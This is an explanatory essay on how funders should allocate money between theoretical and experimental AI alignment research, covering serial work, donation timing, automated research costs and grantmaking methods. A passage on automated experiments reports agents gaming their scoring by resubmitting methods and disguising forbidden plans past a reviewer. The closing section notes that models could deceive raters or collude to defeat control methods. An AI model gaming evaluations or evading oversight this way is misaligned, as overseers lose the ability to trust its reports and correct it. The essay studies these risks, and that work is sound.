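Soares argued in a second post that, if timelines are short, hiring more people can speed up only some alignment research. He distinguished parallel work, which many people can do at the same time, from serial work, in which each step depends on the one before.

Soares illustrated this with an invented case in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a project would complete all the parallel work at once but bring dangerous AI forward by two years. It would make success impossible, because dangerous AI would arrive in 24 years and the four slow pieces need 25. Soares used the example against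 people who justify research that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more.

He thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. In his view, fields such as quantum physics advanced when a generation that had grown up with a slightly wrong theory learned enough from it to replace it. If alignment needs several rounds of this, even many new researchers can't complete them all in five years.

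Ord had made a similar point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which he called serial depth. Some work has to be done in sequence, just as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord saw this as a reason to begin some research early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, compared with Soares's 25.

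Serial work limits how much extra funding can speed up research. Suppose a theory needs six years of serial work and then 12 person-years of parallel work. Three people would finish in ten years, 12 people in seven, and 48 people in a little over six. On the middle timeline, increasing the team from three to 12 raises the theory's chance of being ready in time from 40% to 55%. Increasing it again to 48 raises the chance only to about 60%. If the funder waits three years to begin, a team of 12 finishes in year ten, no sooner than a team of three that starts immediately.

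Serial work is therefore a reason to start a small group early and support it steadily, but not to spend a great deal on theory at once. Starting early doesn't help if the serial work takes too long. On most of the forecasts above, a 25-year problem is hopeless unless there is a long pause or AI systems can do much of the thinking. Soares thought agent foundations deserved far more effort than it was getting, but he was too pessimistic about it to want everyone to work on it.

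His division between serial and parallel work may also be too sharp. One reader objected that researchers may need the results of parallel work to know which serial work to do. The history of research on debate fits this objection, since experiments showed theorists what to fix. Another reader noted that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. The reply was that engineers can use thousands of extra people once somebody knows what to build, and that nobody yet knows this for alignment.

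### Giving now or giving later

A donor can also give later. Ord's 2014 essay gives the best general reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk or on something that others would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He preferred to spend early effort on choosing a direction, improving skills and attracting people, because an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.

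When Ord wrote, surveys of AI researchers put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. He wanted to postpone specific research until a later period, which has already begun according to most of the newer forecasts. Nearsightedness remains a problem mainly for people who expect human-level AI to be far off, who also have the most reason to fund slow theoretical research.

A dollar invested at 5% a year after inflation becomes $1.41 in seven years. But on the middle timeline, there is a 45% chance that the critical systems will arrive first, so the saved dollar is worth only 0.55 × 1.41, or about 78 cents. It is worth 28 cents on the short timeline and $1.24 on the long one. These figures overstate the value of waiting, because a grant made in year seven still needs time to produce results.

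These estimates also assume that other donors will give no more in seven years than they do now. If AI company shareholders give away billions and the field's funding triples, then with logarithmic returns a dollar does a third as much good, and the $1.24 falls to about 41 cents. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the new money well, so it considers money received today worth more than money received in two years. The same reasoning applies to training mathematicians, who may need several years before they can supervise others.

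*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates the best spending schedule and also favours spending more now. It treats the field's money as a single budget, though a real donor controls only part of it and can't be sure how the others will respond. The estimate also dates from when the FTX Foundation was still one of the field's main funders. FTX's later bankruptcy showed that waiting is also dangerous because money promised for the future may disappear.

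These arguments are not equally strong for the two kinds of research. Delaying a serial project delays its completion by the same amount, and more funding later can't recover the lost time. Experiments on a future model have to wait until the model exists, and a large team can then do many of them quickly. A patient donor might therefore fund a small theory group now and save some of the money for experiments on later models. If timelines are short, saving money for later makes little sense, because the models that matter may arrive within a year or two.

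Coefficient Giving deals with uncertainty about timelines partly by dividing its staff. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across timelines. The head of the organisation's AI safety grantmaking has shortened his timelines, but thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long.

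A team that plans only for the next few years would probably reject a ten-year theory project, and would be right to, given its assumptions. Yet Coefficient Giving made its large grant to Resolution in the same year that it was speeding up its other grants because of short timelines. The grant is easier to justify if much of Resolution's theory becomes usable in far less than ten years. On the table's short timeline, a theory that takes three years is ready in time in 44% of cases, nearly three times as often as one that takes ten.

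## Automated research and the cost of theory and experiment

Resolution expects to work faster than earlier theory groups because AI systems will do much of the research. If it is right, a ten-year programme could take only a few years, but it would need money for much more than salaries.

### What theory costs when machines do part of it

Foundational research used to be cheaper than other safety research because a theorist needed little more than a salary. Resolution, however, plans to spend heavily on computing, both on processors for small and medium-sized experiments and on tokens for what it calls semiautomated reasoning. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. When it announced its grant, Resolution said that the conditional $52 million depends partly on how much compute it needs. It expects most of its impact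 to come from large-scale automation, and hopes to raise at least ten times its initial budget if the early work succeeds.

Resolution also predicts that AI companies will keep some of their best models to themselves for long periods. A company might lend such a model only to an organisation with strong security, which small groups would struggle to afford. Theorists who rely on these models would therefore lose some of their independence from AI companies.

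A single result can still be very cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, all from an early version of Astra. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem. The estimate excludes the work of the people who prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

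A research budget also has to cover failed attempts. For a larger release in October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem and the failures took as long as the successes, the total time per success was about 32 hours.

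Hard problems can take far more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model needed about 88 hours for the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify its solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A theory group that attempts many hard problems could easily spend more on tokens than on people.

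### Resolution's case for automating theory

Resolution thinks automated safety research has recently become possible. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can now run experiments. Models have also begun to do original mathematics. Resolution gives the example of a model that disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model did this in May 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating it.

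Once machines can produce research in bulk, people need a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution proposes using proofs and experiments as two separate filters, and argues that the extra filter from theory lets people automate more of the research. It estimates that a proof is worth a thousand experiments and even a rough proof is worth hundreds, but it gives no measurements to support those numbers.

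In the earlier example of checking 1,000 ideas, one check left 8 sound ideas among 107, while two left about 6 among 16. If people have time to examine 107 ideas closely, the second check is a slight loss, because it discards about 2 sound ideas they would otherwise have examined.

Now suppose machines produce 10,000 ideas of the same quality. One check leaves 1,070, but people can examine only 107 of these, so they still find 8 sound ones, the same number as they found with 1,000 ideas. A second check leaves about 163, including 64 sound ones, and people who examine 107 of these will find about 42 sound ones.

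Resolution expects even a formally verified proof to need supporting experiments. Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing software that lets one model check its work against another company's model. Resolution also expects people and agents to build results together gradually, at least at first, instead of agents working alone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also thinks automation is very important and has a real chance of working, though it could fail in many ways. But he would first automate experimental research, where feedback is clearer, and then use the resulting AI researchers on harder conceptual problems. On his view, a donor interested in automation should begin with language-model safety. Resolution would fund both kinds of research from the start, because it needs theory to judge what the automated experimenters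 produce.

### How automated research could mislead people

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The main risk it describes is that people and machines will together produce a convincing assessment that a new AI system is safe when it isn't. Two of the four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution. They take these objections seriously but are attempting automation anyway.

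They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such standards, though people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones where people make systematic errors of judgment, and safety research has many of them. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers have to test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much evidence the result provides about the risk of disaster.

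People can also make mistakes when they combine studies that are individually correct. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the results are not evidence either way. The chance that the system is secretly pursuing its own goals is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

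Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect machines' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the errors left are likely to be the ones people miss. Copies of the same model also share blind spots. Models also make some errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Reviewers would have to find these errors in many more papers, some with arguments they can't follow.

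In other sciences, researchers correct such errors through further experiments. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but eventually gave up the idea. In AI safety, researchers might discover the error only when it causes a disaster.

These objections weaken Resolution's argument about filters. If the same model writes the proof and runs the experiment, the two checks may fail together. In the example with 10,000 ideas, a second check that always agreed with the first would remove nothing more, and people would again find only 8 sound ideas.

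But the objections also raise problems that theorists could work on. Bowkis and colleagues want to know when a model trained on tasks people can check will also do well on tasks people can't check, which is partly a question for learning theory. They also want better methods of supervision. Debate, for example, treats an argument as a chain of deductions, and nobody has worked out how to use it to combine many uncertain studies that might all be wrong for the same reason.

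### Evidence from automated experiments

The best evidence so far for automated experiments comes from well-defined tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known failures of language models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

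For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents knew nothing about.

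Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $130 excludes the cost of the processors used for training and the human work of preparing the tests.

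Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't try their ideas and revise them. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so some of it was luck. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents. Still, the cost difference is so large that agents could be the cheaper way to search for training methods even if the comparison were much less favourable to them.

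The agents also did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they began with a researcher's idea. This suggests experienced people add little once somebody has set the target. But people chose the ten failures and how to measure them. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that has no test. Some serious failures might also appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower.

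The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to win could be more difficult to catch.

### Evidence from automated mathematics

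The October release contained 722 manuscripts. According to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The company also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reported that the company revised another 14. Those 17 are a little over 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has yet checked all the others.

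In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

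Even a Lean proof leaves some checking to people. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes problem didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones. A safety researcher could likewise have a valid proof and still misunderstand why a method works.

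People who can do this checking are scarce, and OpenAI isn't always paying them. Later in October it announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logical problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that three computer scientists, including two who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the result without pay. They stressed that their involvement didn't certify it. The problem is famous enough to attract volunteers, but an obscure theorem about supervising AI probably isn't, so a funder of automated theory should expect to pay reviewers.

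Progress has nevertheless been very fast. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI researchers claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems, and at least five of its proofs were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found a mistake in one proof the company had been confident about. By October 2026 the question was how to check hundreds of results at once.

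### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

A theorem is useful for safety only if its definitions fit the real problem. Suppose a theorist defines an honest AI system as one that never writes a false sentence. A machine might prove that some training method always produces honest systems, and Lean might confirm every step. The resulting system could still mislead people by leaving out important facts. A person has to notice that the definition is bad, because Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from it.

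Resolution believes that machines are still worse than the best researchers at choosing definitions and deciding which theorems are worth proving. The mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar division of labour. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work. The key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American attributes such achievements more to great patience than to deep insight.

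There is some evidence on the other side. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because the questions were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer when asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, finding an interesting question in geometry is easier than finding the question whose answer would make an AI system safe, since any true and surprising answer in geometry is worth having.

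If people still have to choose the questions, automation will reduce the cost of theory less than the cost of experiments. Suppose a theory project costs $100,000, half for finding the right question and definitions and half for proofs. If machines make the proofs ten times cheaper, the project costs $55,000. Suppose an experimental project also costs $100,000, but only $10,000 of that is for deciding what to measure. If machines make the rest ten times cheaper, the project costs $19,000. A dollar would then buy 1.8 times as much theory as before and 5.3 times as much experimental work.

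This doesn't mean the next dollar should go to experiments. If every dollar in a field buys ten times as much work, the field also already has ten times as much work done. With logarithmic returns, these two effects cancel, and the next dollar does as much good as before. If returns diminish more slowly, following a square root (η = 0.5), it does about 3.2 times as much good. If they diminish faster than logarithmically, with η = 2, it does only a tenth as much.

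When the two fields depend on each other, cheaper experiments can even increase the share of funding that should go to theory. In the earlier example of alternating rounds of theory and testing, progress was fastest when theory got 31% of the money. With the savings just described, the best share for theory rises to about 43%, because theory is now a larger part of the cost of each round.

Automation also changes who can do the work. The mathematician who could produce 1 unit of theory or 0.3 units of experiment might reach 0.8 units of experiment with a coding agent. Switching to experiments would then make sense if a unit of experiment were worth more than 1.25 units of theory, instead of 3.3. But if AI also tripled the mathematician's output of theory, the threshold would rise to 3.75. So coding agents weaken Manheim's fifth premise only if they help mathematicians more with experiments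 than other AI tools help them with theory. Engineers can also now ask a model for a proof, but many couldn't tell whether its definitions made sense.

### Whether to wait for the machines

If machines will soon do theory much more cheaply, a donor could save the money and pay for the same theorems later. This argument is strong for proofs of clearly stated results and for much of language-model safety, since agents can already search for training methods at $4 an hour.

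The argument for waiting is weaker for finding the right questions. Suppose people need four years to settle a theory's questions and definitions and six more to prove its results. Suppose also that three years from now, machines can prove theorems ten times as fast as people. Theorists who start today finish the definitions after four years and have the proofs about seven months later. If the funder waits three years to hire them, they finish three years later. On the middle timeline used earlier, the theory is ready before the critical systems in about 72% of cases if the theorists start now and 52% if the funder waits.

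But if AI can also settle questions and definitions ten times as fast, starting now saves only about four months, and the chances are 78% and 76%. A donor deciding whether to wait therefore needs to estimate when AI will acquire research judgement, and the number of theorems it can prove is poor evidence of that.

Researchers acquire this judgement through long experience and close mentoring, so a funder can't expect experienced theorists to be available as soon as the machines are ready. Resolution also hopes to collect data on how skilled researchers make their choices and use it to improve the models' judgement. The experiment by Chen and colleagues slightly weakens this reply, because researchers' ideas gave the agents no advantage. But those ideas were about how to reach a fixed target, and the experiment didn't test whether researchers were better at choosing targets.

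Checking is the hardest part of the research to postpone, because a donor who waits for AI systems to work out how to supervise AI will need some way to tell whether their answer is right. If Bowkis and colleagues are correct that human approval is a poor guide here, people need better methods of supervision before they hand over the research, and they have to develop those methods without relying on those systems. AI can help with the proofs, provided people can follow the argument.

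Like the argument from serial work, these replies support starting with a small group of theorists. A funder can hold back most of the money for computing until models can use it well. Resolution's grant works partly like this, since nearly a third of it is conditional.

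## How funders estimate marginal value and choose

A funder who wants to start with a small group of theorists still has to pick the group and decide how much to give it. Nobody can measure how much safer a theorem will make future AI systems. Some funders ask several people for numerical guesses and combine them by a fixed rule. Others commission expert reviews and then debate how to interpret them.

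### How the S-process combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn, combines numbers by a method it calls the S-process, where the "S" stands for simulation. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the funders first agree on a group of evaluators. The evaluators read the applications and discuss them over a series of meetings, using an app that simulates the resulting grants.

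For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good successive amounts of money would do. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he would value letting that evaluator direct successive amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the evaluators and the funder adjust their curves during the round, and that the funder can still change the final amounts.

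In 2021 the evaluators made each curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. The software then took the evaluators in turn, using each one's curves to determine which applicant got the next $1,000. Evaluators could also assign money to "hold", which returned it to the funder for later, so a grant had to look better than both other grants and saving the money.

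Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 and take turns giving it away, $100,000 at a time. The table shows, in invented units, how much good each evaluator thinks the first, second and third $100,000 given to each of three applicants would do.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 9, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Model-testing project | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Training course | 5, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 2 |

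On each of their first two turns, Ana gives $100,000 to the theory group and Ben gives $100,000 to the testing project. On her third turn, Ana values another $100,000 for the theory group at 3. She values it at 4 for the testing project, because Ben has already given that project $200,000, and at 5 for the training course, so she funds the course. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the testing project. The theory group ends up with $200,000, the testing project with $300,000 and the course with $100,000.

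If the software had averaged the two sets of curves instead, the theory group would have received $100,000 and the course $200,000. If every grant had needed both evaluators' approval, the theory group would have received nothing. Taking turns lets one evaluator fund research that no other evaluator believes in. This helps unusual theory, but it also means that one person's mistakes can get funded. The result also depends on how much money the funder trusts each evaluator to direct. If he let Ben direct $500,000 of the $600,000, the theory group would again get only $100,000.

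The fund now adds a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. In 2025 it directed about a tenth of the money.

Two features of the 2021 curves could hurt small theory groups. First, each curve was a straight line that fell to zero at the amount the group could use, unless an evaluator bent it. Suppose a group's first dollar is worth 10 and the money runs out when the next dollar to any group is worth 5. A group that truthfully says it needs $200,000 gets $100,000, but it would get the full $200,000 if it persuaded the evaluator that it could use $400,000. A large organisation can make that claim more easily than a small theory group can. Second, the curves could only slope downwards, so they couldn't show that a new team's first dollars may be worth little until it reaches a minimum budget.

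### Who evaluates theory, and where the next dollar goes

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. About $1.15 million of this, or 3%, went to CORAL, Timaeus, John Wentworth, David Lorell and the Agent Foundations Field Network. The round had a main group of six evaluators and two specialised groups of three, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness, though all could support any eligible application. The freedom group directed 4.7% of its recommended funding to these five recipients, the main group 2.4% and the fairness group nothing. With so few evaluators, replacing two or three could double or halve what theorists receive.

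The Survival and Flourishing Fund also simulated what would have happened with a larger budget and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Average and marginal value differ greatly.

| Recipient | Actual round | Share of an extra $5 million | Share of an extra $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.61 million (4.7%) | $30,000 (0.6%) | $160,000 (1.1%) |
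| Timaeus | $276,000 (0.8%) | $100,000 (2%) | $450,000 (3%) |
| METR | $548,000 (1.6%) | $220,000 (4.4%) | $1.21 million (8.1%) |

A donor who copied the actual round would have given MIRI nearly six times as much as Timaeus, but the simulation of the next $5 million gave Timaeus more than three times as much as MIRI. The simulation still relies on the opinions of the same few evaluators, who had less reason to check the parts of their curves beyond the actual budget.

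The 2026 main round was nearly twice as large. By mid-October the Survival and Flourishing Fund was recommending $63.13 million across 115 grants, about $1.4 million less than it had first announced, and it warned that details could still change. Manifund reports that the freedom evaluators directed $31.22 million, compared with the $2–4 million the fund had expected. The main group directed $13.49 million, within the fund's estimate of $10–20 million.

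The overall budget isn't fixed either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares the amounts granted with the fund's estimates back to 2019, and no round fell below its estimate. The fund may just forecast cautiously, but if Tallinn gives more when evaluators find more good projects, a strong theory application can attract new money without taking it from an experimental one.

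The curves don't determine every funding decision. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the S-process, acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays and that some applications that evaluators recommended did not advance. The fund asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It also withdrew its recommendation for one independent theorist because of his public statements.

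### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have covered much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. After one of the most thorough reviews of foundational AI safety research that any funder has published, it gave $500,000 instead.

MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For instance, someone with no time to calculate a distant digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit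 a one-in-ten chance.

Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisors then discussed it for a day. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

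The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036.

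Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give something anyway. It doubted its own verdict because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about such questions longest, was the most optimistic. It credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and bringing people into the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

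Open Philanthropy did not arrive at an estimate of marginal value for its grant to MIRI. It thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it felt best signalled its attitude. The signal mattered because other donors were watching. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date, but its plans for growth still depended on other people's donations.

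A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, aiming to cover about half its budget. One reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had very positively reviewed logical induction, the result that outsiders hadn't been able to assess in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisors' views still left it sceptical, but it now had a better case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

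Open Philanthropy used a different method for later grants. A committee's combined judgments determined the size of a two-year, $2.65 million grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Another grant of $7.7 million followed in 2020, bringing Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 to about $14.6 million.

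The first reviews were weaker evidence than they seem. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its research had made substantial progress. Suppose a funder starts with a 50% chance that the progress is substantial, and thinks a reviewer has a 70% chance of being unimpressed if it is and a 90% chance if it isn't. An unfavourable review then lowers the funder's estimate only to about 44%, while a favourable one raises it to 75%, because favourable reviews are rare when little progress has been made.

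On those assumptions, Open Philanthropy was right to give the 2017 review a lot of weight, though it should have given it less if it had to approach many people before finding an enthusiastic reviewer. The choice of advisors could also have influenced the first verdict. Olah and Amodei had just proposed a rival agenda, and Open Philanthropy already suspected that safety research worked best when closely tied to advanced machine learning.

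Later events don't clearly support either side. MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope in the research, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI well before 2036. But Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who co-wrote one of the papers in the 2016 review, now work at Resolution, which received 320 times as much from the same funder. Resolution also works on oversight and learning theory, so the later grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving changed its mind about agent foundations.

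### Whether unclear feedback should count against theory

Slow feedback costs money because a funder pays for failed projects for longer. Suppose every project needs $100,000 a year for four years and one in four succeeds. If a funder can recognise and stop failing experimental projects after a year, four experimental projects cost $700,000: $400,000 for the success and $100,000 for each failure. If nobody can tell which theory projects have failed until the end, four of those cost $1.6 million. A theoretical success must then do about 2.3 times as much good as an experimental one to be equally cost-effective, so a funder who requires this isn't biased against theory.

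A funder who can't tell good proposals from bad ones should value each at the average for the whole group. If one theory proposal in 20 would do 100 units of good and the others none, a grant chosen at random is worth 5 units on average, more than an experimental grant that reliably does 4. If readily available funding attracts more weak applicants until only one proposal in 50 is good, the average falls to 2. Uncertainty alone is no reason to reject theory, but it is a reason to expand funding slowly and to favour people with a record of good research.

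Funders can be biased towards work their staff know how to judge. Open Philanthropy admitted that the 21 research areas in its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three, including conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those three.

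Yet in the same call, Open Philanthropy argued that many existing safety methods would probably stop working on superintelligence, and that the solution seemed to require fundamental research. Its favourite topics included a theoretical one, estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, which is close to ARC's work on heuristic explanations. It mainly discouraged research whose questions were still vague.

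That may have been sensible given the evaluators it had. But a subject that staff find hard to judge may still be valuable, and it may be underfunded only because it is hard to judge. In that case, hiring a few evaluators who can follow the mathematics might help theory more than spending the same money on additional grants.

### Trial grants

A small grant pays for some research and can also help a funder decide whether to make a larger one. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and experiments do 1 unit of good per dollar. A new theory group has a 20% chance of being excellent and doing 3 units of good per dollar. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 units per dollar, so the funder shouldn't give it the whole $10 million.

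The funder could instead give the group $500,000 for two years and then commission a review. Suppose an excellent group has an 80% chance of a favourable review and a poor one has a 20% chance. After a favourable review, the group has a 50% chance of being excellent, so each further dollar is worth 1.5 units and the funder should give it the remaining $9.5 million. On average, the trial loses 200,000 units because the first $500,000 would have done more good in experiments, but the better decision afterwards gains about 1.5 million units.

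Now suppose the review is less reliable, with a 60% chance of approving an excellent group and a 40% chance of approving a poor one. Even after a favourable review, the group would be worth only 0.8 units per dollar. The funder would choose experiments whatever the reviewer concluded, so the trial would be a waste. Before funding a trial, a funder should ask what result would change the next grant and whether anyone could recognise that result within two years.

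A trial can also take too long. On the short timeline used earlier, the critical systems have a 50% chance of arriving before a two-year trial ends. A mathematician with a permanent university post may also be unwilling to leave it for two years of funding. Coefficient Giving says it prefers to bet heavily from the start when it has high confidence in a team, as it did with Resolution. It made part of that grant conditional, which kept some of the benefit of a trial.

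### How widely to spread the money

Under the equal-marginal-value rule, a large funder should usually support many projects, while a small donor should back only the best one. Small donors sometimes spread their gifts to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. Suppose the next $100,000 would do 3 units of good per dollar if given to a theory group and 1.5 if spent on experiments. A donor who splits it equally expects 2.25 units per dollar instead of 3. Splitting makes the donor's own record less risky but hardly changes the risk to everyone else, which depends on what the whole field funds. A small donor who worries that the field relies too much on language-model safety should give everything to foundational research, because that moves the field towards balance.

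The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulations can help small donors find organisations that need more money, since each figure is roughly how much more an organisation could use at a given level of funding. But other donors may be reading the same list. If ten people had each given $50,000 to Timaeus after seeing it in 2025, they would have given more than the fund's evaluators recommended even from an extra $15 million. Donors can easily guard against this by asking the organisation how much it has raised since the list came out.

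Matching offers also affect how much a small gift adds. Of the $276,000 that the fund recommended for Timaeus, $206,000 was payable only if other donors contributed. If the match were one to one, a $1,000 gift would bring Timaeus $2,000, or only $1,000 if other donors would have claimed the whole match anyway.

### When safety methods fail together

Spreading money across projects protects a large funder only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason. Open Philanthropy warned in its 2025 call for proposals that most of the techniques that might make early transformative AI safe depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. Dozens of projects that rely on this assumption could fail together. Training on human ratings fails if a model can deceive its raters. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models may fail if the models can collude undetected or reliably tell a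 test from a real chance to do harm.

Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of working, and one working method is enough. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 75%. But suppose both methods work only if AI can't outsmart its overseers. There is a 60% chance that this condition holds, and if it does, each method independently has a five in six chance of working. Each method still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 58%. Adding more methods that depend on the same condition can't raise it above 60%.

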